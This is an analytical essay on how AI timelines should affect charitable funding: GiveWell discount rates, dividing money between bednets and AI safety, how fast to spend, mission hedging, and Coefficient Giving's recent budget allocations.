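That answer still looks right for most of GiveWell's grants. Its main programs save children's lives soon after the money is spent. GiveWell directed $427 million in its 2025 reporting year and estimates that the programs it supported will save 86,000 lives (GiveWell 2026). *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a $276 million grant for 92 million bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell expects the nets to avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for roughly every $4,100. Net coverage is usually low by the second or third year after a campaign, so nearly all of these deaths would be averted by about 2032. Transformative AI, which some forecasters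 expect before then, would make the nets pointless only if it ended malaria in the country almost immediately.

A higher rate would still reduce the value of the extra income that GiveWell expects from nets. Joshi's results for 5% and 10% suggest that at 7% nets would lose around a tenth of their estimated value. GiveWell's ordinary errors are much larger. Its early funding for New Incentives, which pays caregivers to have children vaccinated, averted about 8,000 deaths, twice the 4,000 GiveWell had predicted. In a water program it funded, only about a third as many people as expected treated their water with chlorine.

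A higher discount rate that lowered cost-effectiveness by a tenth could matter for programs close to GiveWell's bar. GiveWell lowered that bar this year from eight to six times its benchmark, which represents the value of cash transfers, and estimated that this might allow about $90 million in extra grants. If those grants are spread evenly between six and eight times the benchmark, the ones below about 6.7 would miss the bar after losing a tenth. They come to about $30 million, or 3% of the roughly $1 billion GiveWell expects to grant in the year.

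Even this figure is probably too high. GiveWell sets its cost-effectiveness bar at the level where it expects to fund every program above it. If a new discount rate lowered every program's estimate by the same proportion, GiveWell could lower the bar to match and fund the same programs. A change in the rate redirects money only when it lowers some programs' estimates proportionally more than others.

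Deworming is the clearest case, but it matters less to GiveWell than it once did. Deworming charities were among GiveWell's top charities in 2020 but no longer are, and its 2026 research plan does not mention them. On Joshi's 2022 figures, the SCI Foundation would still be about seven times as cost-effective as cash transfers at a 7% discount rate, which is above GiveWell's current funding bar, but it would fall below the bar at 10%.

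The discount rate could soon matter more because of GiveWell's work on livelihoods. In late 2025 GiveWell began focusing more on programs that raise the incomes of very poor people, and it is taking two years to test whether to fund more of them. The candidates include cash transfers, small loans, and "graduation" programs, which give families productive assets, training and a short-term income. GiveWell notes that the gains from graduation programs persist after the support ends. If it assumes those gains last for decades, using a 7% rate instead of 4% could determine whether such a program qualifies. The rate would matter much less for cash that families mostly spend within a few years.

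Malaria will remain a large part of the portfolio in any case. GiveWell (2026) aims to make at least $2.5 billion in new malaria grants from 2027 through 2032, and possibly several times as much. Over that period, the date AI arrives may matter more through its effect on how long the surviving children live than through its effect on their later earnings, and the 4% discount rate does not cover lifespan. Under the 2020 method, an averted death counts the same whether the child lives 60 more years or dies in a catastrophe after ten. If the risk of extinction is 0.225% a year, Coefficient Giving's old allowance, a child who would otherwise live 60 more years can expect about 56. At 1% a year, the child can expect 45, a loss of a quarter, which is much more than nets lose through the discount on income. If AI made longer lives possible, averting a death would be worth more instead.

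Either correction would affect nets, malaria medicine and vaccines similarly, because all of them mainly save young children, so GiveWell's ranking of them would barely change. The correction would matter much more to a donor choosing between GiveWell's programs and work on AI safety, a comparison that is not part of GiveWell's model.

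## Why would a large funder divide its money between causes?

A funder that pays for both bednets and AI safety has to compare the two, which GiveWell can avoid. It will often want to divide its money rather than give everything to the cause that looks better, because the best opportunities in a field run out. The first nets go to the districts with the most malaria, and later money pays for nets in districts with less.

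Suppose the last dollar spent in field A does twice as much good as the last dollar spent in field B. The funder should then move money from B to A. Each move narrows the gap, because the funder takes the best remaining opportunities in A and gives up the worst ones in B. Once the last dollar does equal good in both fields, moving more money doesn't help. This rule of equal marginal returns compares last dollars, not averages, so a field with an excellent record may still deserve none of next year's increase.

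*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) illustrates the rule with a grantmaker choosing between malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer in the United States. In 2019 malaria killed 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa, while cancer killed about 7,420 in all high-income countries combined. A year's course of preventive malaria drugs costs $5 to $6.50 per child. The grantmaker should start with malaria and turn to cancer only when an extra dollar would save no more lives from malaria than from cancer. No existing philanthropy is rich enough to reach that point. Following the rule can therefore lead even a very large funder to put all its money into one of two fields.

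### Two bets that pay off in different futures

AI timelines complicate the rule because the funder does not know when transformative AI will arrive. A funder with $100 million might have two possible bets. The short-timeline bet does good only if transformative AI arrives within ten years, which the funder thinks has probability p. The long-timeline bet does good only if it arrives later or never. In this example, if a bet's timeline proves correct, the value of the last dollar spent on it is proportional to x^(−η), where x is the total spent on that bet and η (eta) measures how fast returns diminish. (GiveWell's discount rate uses the same letter for the falling value of income, but here it describes a supply of grants.) Doubling the spending cuts the value of the last dollar by 29% if η is 0.5, by half if η is 1, and by three quarters if η is 2.

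Let s be the share of the budget that goes to the short-timeline bet. The last dollar there has an expected value proportional to p × s^(−η), and the last dollar on the other bet has (1 − p) × (1 − s)^(−η). Setting the two equal gives:

s/(1 − s) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/η)

Now suppose new evidence doubles the funder's probability of short timelines from 30% to 60%.

| η | Best short-timeline share at 30% | Best share at 60% | Budget wasted by keeping the old split |
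|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 69% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 17% |
| 2 | 40% | 55% | 9% |

The last column shows how much a funder loses by ignoring the new forecast. With η at 0.5, a funder that keeps its old split does only as much good as one that has 30% less money but adjusts its split.

A 60% chance of short timelines justifies spending 60% of the budget on that scenario only when η is 1. If returns fall more slowly than that, the budget split should change more than the probability does. If they fall faster, it should change less (half as much in the example when η is 2), because the neglected bet still has excellent opportunities left.

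The example also assumes that a dollar does equal good on either bet when that bet succeeds. If a dollar on the short-timeline bet instead does k times as much good, k multiplies p/(1 − p) in the formula. With k = 10 and η = 1, a 30% chance of short timelines justifies spending 81% of the budget on the short-timeline bet.

Other donors matter too, because x should include everyone's spending. Suppose others have already put $100 million into the long-timeline bet and nothing into the short one. With p at 30% and η at 1, the combined $200 million should split 60 to 140, so the funder should put $60 million of its own $100 million into the short-timeline bet. Somebody who saw only that funder's budget might conclude that it thought short timelines twice as likely as it does. (A small donor barely changes x, so the same rule gives different advice.)

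### How fast do returns actually fall?

The best-documented estimate is for global health. In 2021 Open Philanthropy modeled GiveWell's opportunities with η at 0.375, which means that doubling the funding lowers the value of the last dollar by 23%. It based this figure on a curve fitted to GiveWell's own projections, about which GiveWell was quite uncertain. In 2020 GiveWell had found about $210 million of grants at ten times the value of cash transfers. As an early check, the curve predicts from that figure $380 million at eight times, close to the roughly $400 million GiveWell was expecting.

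Later figures fit the model less well. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, reported that GiveWell was on track to find at least $600 million of opportunities at that level, rather than the $430 million they had expected. Research had moved the whole curve outward within nine months. If η is 0.375, this year's cut in GiveWell's bar from eight to six times cash should more than double what it can fund. But GiveWell expected the cut to add only $90 million, less than a fifth of what it was then planning to grant. Over a single year, returns probably fall faster than the model implies, because staff need time to find and check new grants.

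Returns to research and advocacy seem to fall faster. Open Philanthropy initially assumed that they were logarithmic, meaning η of 1. Berger and Favaloro explain the difference with hypothetical numbers. A bednet charity's first $10 million might have a cost-effectiveness of 1,100x and its next $10 million 1,000x, because it can buy more nets for a neighboring area with slightly less malaria. For a charity that researches malaria treatments, the figures might be 2,000x and 500x, because it may not find enough specialists to hire.

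*Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, provides some theory behind these curves. It starts from the amount of money that a field can absorb at a cost-effectiveness of q or better. If that amount is proportional to q^(−α), and funders take the best grants first, then the value of the last dollar is proportional to x^(−1/α), where x is total spending, so η is 1/α. When a funder doubles its bar, the minimum cost-effectiveness it will accept, the room for funding falls by half if η is 1 and by 84% if η is 0.375. Fields with flat curves therefore gain and lose the most when a funder's bar moves.

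The only published figure for how quickly returns diminish in AI safety seems to be an intuition from 2016. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, guessed that a funder could take the best opportunities in a field such as AI risk or farm animal welfare with tens of millions of dollars a year, and that beyond that, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. If the power-law formula holds, this implies an η of about 0.7, which would raise the short-timeline share in the example from 23% to 64%. But AI safety was a much smaller field then. It now has more organizations and trained researchers to fund, so funders can spend more before returns fall to the same level, though nobody seems to have measured whether returns now diminish at a different rate.

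Even rough estimates of η help in interpreting a funder's budget. Suppose a funder spends $100 million each on AI safety and global health, the last dollar does equal good in both, and η is 1 for AI and 0.375 for health. If its total budget doubles to $400 million, the best split is about $143 million for AI and $257 million for health. AI's share falls from 50% to 36% even though the funder's view of AI has not changed. If instead the total stays at $200 million and shorter timelines double the value of every AI dollar, AI should get about $152 million.

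Other donors make returns fall even more slowly as a funder gives more. Berger and Oehlsen point out in *Our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommendations* that GiveWell's other supporters would pay for many of its best grants anyway, so Open Philanthropy's money went to opportunities farther down the list, where returns change less. GiveWell raised $307 million from those supporters in 2024. On the 0.375 curve, adding $100 million to that total lowers the value of the last dollar by only about 10%.

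### When there is no common unit

Equalizing marginal returns requires a single measure of good. Coefficient Giving has one within global health, the value of giving $1 to somebody who earns $50,000 a year, but it is less reliable than it sounds. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), published by Coefficient Giving, describes an exercise in which Coefficient Giving and GiveWell assessed samples of each other's grants. They agreed closely about GiveWell's grants. For Coefficient Giving's grants, which include much more policy work and research, Coefficient Giving's estimates were roughly three times GiveWell's. The gap was 27% in a similar exercise in 2022. Mainly because of the wider gap, Coefficient Giving changed its conversion between the two organizations' units, which made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better.

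These two organizations share a history, and both want to help people in poor countries. Comparing a bednet with AI safety raises harder questions, such as how much people who are not yet born should count. Under worldview diversification, a funder avoids comparing everything on one scale by giving a separate budget to each set of moral and factual assumptions it finds plausible.

Karnofsky's main example was campaigns against cages for hens, which he estimated spared over 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gains two years that are 25% better, the equivalent of a year of hen life costs about one cent. GiveWell's figure for a year of human life was then about $100. Somebody who values a hen's year at a hundredth of a person's should therefore prefer the hens by 100 to one, but anyone who thinks hens do not matter should give them nothing, and better data on cages would not settle how much hens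 matter.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, an explainer from late 2025, lists four worldviews. One favors measurable gains for people, often the poorest. Another prioritizes global catastrophic risks, a third prioritizes scientific and technological progress, and the last extends moral concern to animals.

Karnofsky offers several reasons for funding more than one worldview, one of which is the equal marginal returns argument again. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others, and that giving a worldview ten times the money does twice as much good. Putting everything into the best one yields 10 units, while an even split yields 14. With η at 0.7, the optimal split gives the best worldview a little over half the money and yields 15.7. The argument also depends on the gap being modest, because putting everything into the best worldview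 would beat an even split if it were more than nine times as good as the others.

The other reasons do not depend on a common scale. One is moral uncertainty. When worldviews disagree about whose welfare counts, there may be no neutral way to choose between them, so Coefficient Giving divides money according to how credible it finds each one. Another is fairness. Karnofsky imagines that people with different values, before knowing which of them will be rich, might agree that whoever ends up much richer will fund everyone's causes up to the point of diminishing returns. In his figures, a rich person who keeps a tenth of the money for their own cause loses only half of the good they care about, and everyone else gains a great deal.

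Option value is the most practical reason. Hiring good grantmakers and building up a field takes years, so a funder that already works in several areas can expand quickly in whichever one later looks best. For example, a funder that had dropped AI in 2016 because malaria nets seemed the best use of its money would have had to start from nothing when forecasters began to expect advanced AI sooner.

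Open Philanthropy itself raised an obvious objection to separate budgets in 2021. If two programs have different cost-effectiveness bars, moving money to the one with the higher bar does more good. At a bar of 2,000x, a healthy year of life costs $50, and at 1,000x it costs $100. Moving $10 million from the last grants in the second budget to similar grants at the first budget's bar would buy 100,000 more healthy years. Coefficient Giving's main stated reason for trying to keep its global health bar level with GiveWell's is that such shifts would do more good if the bars differed.

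Dickens (2016), in *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?*, made a stronger version of the objection, arguing that a large foundation should concentrate on a few causes because returns do not fall fast enough to justify spreading its money widely. Using Open Philanthropy's own estimates, Dickens put cage-free campaigns at about a thousand times the cost-effectiveness of a criminal justice program. If that gap is real, the arithmetic supports Dickens. With η at 0.7, the weaker cause should get about $50 of every million dollars, and even with η at 2 it should get only 3%.

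Karnofsky accepts that a gap of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns. But he thinks such gaps rarely survive doubt about the whole method of calculating them, and once he allows for this doubt, he tends to rate giving under each plausible worldview as roughly similar in value. The explainer goes further and denies that the worldviews share a scale on which gains could go unclaimed. It concedes that Coefficient Giving will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard" and accepts this as a reasonable tradeoff. It also admits that its position rests on a controversial philosophical view.

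A funder can still move money between worldviews without a common scale. Oehlsen describes Coefficient Giving's principle for doing this, which is to make a grant if it does an unusually large amount of good according to one plausible worldview and sacrifices only a normal amount of good according to another. Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, also proposed setting budgets partly by how much is at stake under each worldview, which would let a change in AI timelines affect the split.

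The reply is much stronger for hens than for AI timelines. A funder needs a value judgment to decide whether a hen matters, but it can estimate the probability that transformative AI arrives by 2035 from evidence. Deaths from malaria and deaths from an AI disaster are both human deaths, so a funder that cared only about people alive today could compare bed nets with safety research by the rule in the two-bet example. It would have no moral reason to leave the split alone when its forecast changed. Values matter when the funder decides how much worse the loss of future generations would make an AI disaster. Worldview diversification can therefore justify a lasting budget for global health alongside one for AI, but it is a weak reason to ignore new evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

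Coefficient Giving's leaders disagree about how much diversification adds once causes can be compared in a common unit. Alexander Berger sees some extra value in supporting GiveWell's safer grants alongside riskier policy and research work, as a modest form of worldview diversification. His colleague Otis Reid thinks the cost-effectiveness comparison already covers the benefits.

### Risk aversion and hedging are different reasons

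Karnofsky rejects the assumption, often made by people who think of philanthropy as investing, that a funder spreads its money to avoid the risk of achieving nothing. A philanthropist whose grants all fail suffers no penalty comparable to an investor's ruin, so Open Philanthropy aimed to maximize the expected amount of good and accept the risk. He does value having some successes, partly because a funder whose bets have all failed cannot easily tell bad luck from bad judgment, which is a reason to diversify in order to learn.

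The funder in the two-bet example is also not risk-averse, and splits its money only because returns diminish. If returns stayed constant and short timelines had a 60% chance, a risk-neutral funder would put the whole $100 million into the short-timeline bet. A risk-averse funder might still divide it. If that funder valued total good logarithmically, so that each doubling counted equally, it would choose $60 million and $40 million, the same split that a risk-neutral funder chooses when η is 1. Diminishing returns and risk aversion can produce identical budgets, so outsiders have to look at a funder's stated reasons to tell them apart.

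Hedging, more narrowly, means choosing a grant because it does well in a future where another grant fails. Research on a vaccine that will take twenty years to develop can hedge a grant for AI safety, since the vaccine research is worth most if AI comes late. Bednets are a weak hedge because they do most of their good regardless of when AI arrives. A risk-neutral funder may well support all three, but it would not accept a lower expected return from the vaccine research just because it hedges the safety grant.

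## Should a funder spend faster if AI may come soon?

Whatever causes it supports, a funder also has to decide how fast to spend. Waiting a year lets money earn a return, but AI may arrive in the meantime and make the money useless or unneeded. Suppose the yearly hazard of arrival is h, investments return i a year after inflation, and a dollar given next year does g times as much good as a dollar given now. Waiting a year is better when:

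(1 + i) × (1 − h) × g > 1

With a 5% return and g equal to 1, spending now and waiting a year do the same expected good if the annual hazard is 4.8%, which puts the median arrival about 14 years away. Waiting a year loses 2% of the expected good if the median is ten years away, and 9% if it is five. These losses are small enough that much of the disagreement about how fast to spend is about g.

Funders learn which grants work, and new products such as vaccines create better opportunities. Both raise g. But the cheapest opportunities can disappear as other donors fund them or as poor countries grow richer. People also need help now, but a funder that counts everyone equally cares as much about a child who needs a bednet next year as about one who needs it today. For that funder, present need is a reason to spend faster only if next year's opportunities will be worse.

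### Fast and slow programs

A model from 2022, made for funders of global health and animal welfare, asks both how fast to spend and on what. It grew out of the project behind Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). Fast programs, such as pain relief, do all their good in the first year. Slow programs, such as schooling or animal welfare laws, continue to do good for many years. The funder's money M and the yearly benefit B from past slow programs change as follows:

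dM/dt = rM − F − S

dB/dt = c × S^α − λB

F and S are yearly spending on fast and slow programs, r is the return on savings, and c sets how much benefit slow spending produces. An α below 1 gives diminishing returns, and λ is the rate at which old benefits fade. The model finds the F and S for each year that maximize total benefit, with each year's benefit multiplied by the chance that AGI has not yet arrived. It assumes that slow programs do nothing once AGI arrives. There is also some chance that the funder gets a year's warning of AGI and spends everything it has left on fast programs.

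In the first example, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. Savings grow at 5% a year, other risks add a 3% discount rate, and there is a 50% chance of a warning. The best fast program does five times as much good as the best slow one in its first year, but only a quarter as much in the long run if AI and discounting are ignored. The best schedule still includes some fast programs because the best slow ones are already funded. The second example changes only the timeline, to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, and the best schedule puts more money into fast programs as a result.

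These inputs imply a rough break-even point. If a slow program's total benefit is 20 times its first-year benefit, the benefit fades by about 5% a year. With the 3% discount rate and a constant annual chance of AI arriving, the best fast program beats the best slow one if that chance is above about 12%, which puts the median arrival less than five or six years away.

In 2022, the second example counted as a short timeline. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, written by philosopher Toby Ord in March 2026, describes how the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. By then, the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, was 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. Under the break-even above, Kokotajlo's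 date favors the best fast program and Ord's favors the best slow one. The even shorter forecasts of November 2026 strengthen the case for fast programs, provided that AGI ends slow programs' benefits when it arrives.

According to the model, funders should include AI in the discount rate for slow programs, spend slightly faster than they otherwise would, and consider preparing to spend quickly if a warning comes. The model is meant as an illustration, its results are sensitive to the inputs, and it assumes that opportunities to do good stay the same over time.

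One commenter thought it close to parody for a funder convinced that AGI was imminent to rush to fund short-lived welfare gains instead of trying to influence what happened. This objection is strong if the funder can choose any cause. But a funder committed to health or animals, or one that sees nothing useful to do about AI, still has to choose between fast and slow programs. Another commenter suggested that if a good outcome was near, funders could pay to keep people alive until then, for example with a year of HIV treatment that would be too expensive to provide for life.

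### How much to spend each year

*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) offers a simpler rule for savings set aside for giving. Dickens assumes that money stops mattering at the singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything, and that equal yearly gifts until then would be best if he knew the date. He should give 20% of his starting savings each year if the singularity is five years away, and 10% if it is ten. If both dates are equally likely, he puts half the money on each schedule, which gives 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for the next five. With a full probability distribution and a median of seven years, he should give around 20% of his starting savings in the first year and less in each later year.

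The same rule with the constant hazards used earlier gives these schedules:

| Median arrival | Share given in the first year | Share given in the first three years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 12% | 27% |
| 10 years | 19% | 42% |
| 5 years | 30% | 60% |

Shortening the median timeline from ten years to five raises first-year giving by a little over half. The rule leaves out investment returns and assumes, without modeling it, that the tradeoff between early and late gifts is roughly even.

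Cook and Corlouer do model that tradeoff, for a single funder that controls all the money for AI safety, about $4 billion at the time. Spending builds up research and influence over AI developers, which together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a great deal, then little again. The table shows the average share of capital spent each year from 2022 to 2030 under the best schedule.

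| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near, because the funder has to reach the steep part of the curve in time. If AGI is decades away, it calls for slower spending, because the funder does better to save until it can afford to get there. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. Compared with a constant 4% a year, the best schedule does 39% better with medium difficulty and a median AGI date of 2030, but less than 2% better when the problem is hard and the median is 2050. When Cook later allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year.

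The best spending rate also depends on what happens to leftover money. In an earlier Dickens model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the funder can still do good with its remaining capital after AGI if humanity survives. Under its assumptions, the best choice is to spend nothing on research yet if AGI is very unlikely this decade.

### When other donors will bring more money later

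A single-funder model leaves out the smoothing argument, which is that the last dollar should do equal good in every year, just as it should in every cause. If other donors will give much more later, the last dollar will do less good then, so a donor with cash today should spend early.

Suppose other donors give a field $1 billion in this period and will give $3 billion in the next, and one funder has $4 billion to divide between the two periods. If we ignore investment returns, the funder should spend $3 billion now and $1 billion later, so that the field gets $4 billion in each period. An even split of the funder's money would give the field $3 billion now and $5 billion later.

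However, future gifts are uncertain. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, from the think tank Center for Global Development, estimates that the AI boom could bring $50–100 billion a year in philanthropic spending over the next few years. Coefficient Giving, which uses the smoothing argument itself, points out that the total depends on volatile asset prices, how much of their wealth owners give away soon, and how much of that giving goes to global health and wellbeing. Suppose that in the example, the other funders may give only $1 billion again in the second period. With logarithmic returns, spending $3 billion now beats an even split only if the larger sum is at least 65% likely. At even odds, the best choice is to spend about $2.4 billion now. A funder that doubts the windfall should therefore still speed up its spending, but by less than if it were certain.

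High investment returns are a weaker reason to wait if other donors are earning them too. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, an August 2026 post from a platform that funds charitable projects, describes a hypothetical donor whose $1 billion would be half of this year's philanthropy. If the donor waits for the money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that others hold in AI stocks would also grow tenfold, and the donor's $10 billion would be added to $1 trillion from others.

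Manifund assumes that impact is proportional to a donor's share of all giving, which is close to assuming logarithmic returns. In that case, giving now does about 70 times as much good as giving later. If returns diminish more slowly, with η at 0.375 (Open Philanthropy's old estimate for global health), giving now is only 16% better, though nobody has tested that curve anywhere near a trillion dollars. Growth in other donors' wealth is therefore a decisive reason to hurry only if returns diminish quickly.

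### Organizations need time to grow

The capacity argument is that a working organization takes time to build, even with ample funding. A group that spends $2 million a year and can grow by 50% a year without losing quality needs four years to reach $10 million. If its funder waits until 2029 to start that growth, the group won't be able to use $10 million a year until 2033, however much the funder has saved.

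Manifund adds that, besides time to hire, organizations need time to work out what to do and earn the trust of outsiders, and funders need practice at giving and time to evaluate earlier grants. Ord's example of early growth is Giving What We Can, which he and fellow philosopher Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. By March 2026 more than 10,000 people had joined. Early growth is valuable if timelines are long, but nearly worthless if AI arrives next year.

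The argument supports early spending on things that can grow, such as new organizations, training and trial projects. It does not justify spending the whole endowment early, because nothing would be left to fund those organizations once they had grown. A grant that builds nothing, such as a one-off purchase of medicine, needs a different justification.

### The case for keeping a reserve

MacAskill and Tom Davidson, his colleague at the research organization Forethought, make the main case for saving in its July 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI so quickly that capabilities leap ahead. They think a donor who expects one could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their money by investing before giving, because markets do not seem to have priced it in. They also argue that money will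 still be useful after AGI. Once AI can do the work of researchers and managers, donors can buy that work without years of hiring, and those who adapt faster than large institutions may get far more for their money.

This answers only part of the capacity argument. MacAskill himself worries that giving well at scale might depend on learning from real events in sequence, which no amount of AI labor could speed up. The two also discuss the risks that new money will crowd out a donor's gifts, that a surge in spending will attract grifters, and that donors' values will change while they wait. Donors could guard against the last risk by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

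According to Manifund, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's own figure is 30–50%. Under Dickens's rule, giving 30–50% over three years fits a median AI timeline of roughly 7 to 18 years. Giving only 5% requires either a much longer median timeline or a strong belief that money will do more good during the intelligence explosion.

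Mowshowitz rejects that belief in a comment quoted in the forum discussion of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. He argues that by the time the money has grown, either humanity will have already lost, or funding will be abundant and the moments of greatest leverage will have passed. Another participant traced the disagreement to values. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so saved money could still do a great deal after the danger of extinction has passed. Manifund worries that people may have little influence by then, particularly if they are paying AI systems to decide how to spend the money.

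The likely returns from investing in AI are also disputed. In the comments on Dickens, OscarD reasons that if AI and its supply chains grow from about 3% of the world's capital now to the vast majority, owning a share of them would return about 30 times the investment over the coming decade. Dickens replies that everyone can see how well AI funds have done, so prices should already reflect it, and that stocks that do well for three to five years have tended to lag the market afterward. A funder who saves nearly everything for a tenfold gain is betting both that AI will grow and that current prices underestimate that growth.

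The case for keeping a smaller reserve requires weaker assumptions. A funder that has spent everything cannot respond to a warning, a new technical method or a sudden opening for regulation. In Cook and Corlouer's model, being able to spend 20% of the money in a final year of warning produces 56% more value than having no warning. The possibility of a warning also raises spending in earlier years, so keeping a reserve doesn't have to mean giving slowly now. The 56% figure is doubtful because a reviewer noticed that the value of spending after the warning seemed to depend on the units used for money, which should make no difference.

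Global health funders have a different reason to keep some money. If AI makes investors rich long before it reaches poor countries, an endowment that has grown tenfold could pay for far more health care in the meantime. With η at 0.375, ten times the spending does about 4.2 times the good. But people who died while the funder waited would get nothing, and other newly rich donors might already be funding the best programs.

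### Are AI stocks a good hedge?

Some investors suggest holding AI stocks for a narrower reason, called mission hedging. A climate foundation might own oil stocks so that it has more money if the world burns more oil. Similarly, an AI safety funder might own AI stocks because they should rise most if AI arrives early, when safety work may be most urgent.

An invented example shows when this works. A funder has $100 million to invest and thinks there is a 25% chance that AI comes soon. AI stocks would turn the money into $300 million if AI comes soon and $60 million if it comes late. A broad fund would turn it into $120 million either way, so both choices have the same expected dollar value. If a dollar does twice as much good when AI comes soon as when it comes late, the AI stocks do 30% more expected good than the broad fund. If it does half as much good, because newly rich AI investors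 are already funding safety work, the AI stocks do 21% less.

The second case is a serious possibility, since many future safety donors have their wealth in AI companies. *When to diversify* warns that an endowment is much less useful if it holds the same companies and sectors as other donors to its causes. Such an endowment has the most money when those donors are also rich, and the least when its money would be most needed.

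Volatility reduces the hedge's long-run growth. If AI stocks have the same average yearly return as the market but twice the volatility (30% instead of 15%), they compound at only 1.6% a year when the market compounds at 5%. In *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, Dickens found that AI hedging usually looked worse than a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money, though not under every assumption he tested. Mowshowitz objects that investing in AI may speed up the problem the funder wants to solve. Assets that hold their value when AI stocks crash may better protect a safety funder whose fellow donors own AI companies, because a crash would leave those donors with less to give.

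## How has Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, divided its budget?

Coefficient Giving increased its funding for both AI safety and global health between 2024 and 2026. Its yearly commitments to technical AI safety and related work grew about sixfold, and its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations grew tenfold. Its total budget grew enough to cover both increases without cutting one area to fund the other.

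| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | $100 million | $100 million | $175 million, raised to $1 billion on 23 July |
| Total giving | roughly $670 million | over $1 billion | at least $2.1 billion |

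The AI and biosecurity figures come from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, September 2026). Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people for a field. The 2024 total follows from Coefficient Giving's statement that its giving rose by over 50% in 2025. The 2026 total is the sum of the three rows above it, and is about half of the roughly $4 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in its first eleven years (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

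AI's share of the budget rose from about a quarter in 2024 to about a third in 2025, while GiveWell's fell from 15% to 10%. GiveWell caught up with AI in 2026. Causes outside the table's three rows, such as farm animal welfare and housing, received roughly $500 million in 2025. If that amount stays the same, AI safety and GiveWell will each receive nearly 40% of 2026 commitments.

Many of this year's commitments cover several years, so they don't measure this year's spending. Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, is getting more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three. The biggest health grant provides $212 million of the $276 million for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the campaigns run from 2027 to 2029 (Coefficient Giving, 2026). In December 2025, Coefficient Giving doubted that GiveWell could spend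 even the original $175 million within the year.

Other published figures for AI are smaller because they cover less. Coefficient Giving reports that its funding for technical safety research alone grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The wider category in the table does not list AI policy, so total spending on AI is probably higher than the table shows.

### Slow beginnings and a cut in 2023

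Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It had started funding AI safety two years earlier. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2016 it saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. It could not tell whether tighter regulation, for example, would reduce or increase catastrophic risks, so it funded academic research, new institutions and training, and often supported people who disagreed with each other. Those grants needed years to produce results, which was reasonable for a funder that thought transformative AI would probably take more than 20 years.

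Open Philanthropy gave $100 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2020, $300 million in 2021 and $350 million in 2022. In October 2023, it cut the allocation to $100 million a year for three years. One reason was that its assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. It had also been reconsidering how to divide its money between health and global catastrophic risks, partly because it was finding more good grants to reduce those risks, and it now planned to spend less on health than it had expected. Finally, it had found better opportunities in other health work, such as air quality in South Asia.

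This is the clearest case of Coefficient Giving reducing its planned spending on health while rethinking how much to spend on catastrophic risks. It did not cite AI timelines as a reason, but it did refer vaguely to "events in the world", and ChatGPT had come out less than a year earlier.

Funding for GiveWell's recommendations was the easiest for Open Philanthropy to cut. About 75% of the other health and wellbeing spending planned for 2024 came from budgets that Open Philanthropy had already promised to its program staff. GiveWell also had many large grants just above the cost-effectiveness bar, so raising the bar ruled out many of them at once. By contrast, few other donors support farm animal welfare, and some of the best grants in that area would have gone unfunded without Open Philanthropy.

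AI safety funding did not grow quickly right after the cut. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that the roughly $50 million committed to technical AI safety research in 2024 was too little. He attributed the shortfall to trouble hiring senior staff, disappointing results from earlier grants, and the organization's slowness to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive. None of these reasons involves a belief that AI would arrive late, so the small AI budget of 2024 is weak evidence of the organization's timelines. Berger also called it an open question whether AI progress meant that Good Ventures should spend significantly faster.

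### Why GiveWell's allocation rose to $1 billion

By July 2026 the answer was yes, at least for health. Coefficient Giving gave three reasons for spending faster and ranked them.

The most important factor was that it expected much more money for global health in the future, both from Good Ventures and from other donors. Given that expectation, the smoothing and capacity arguments from the previous section both favor spending early.

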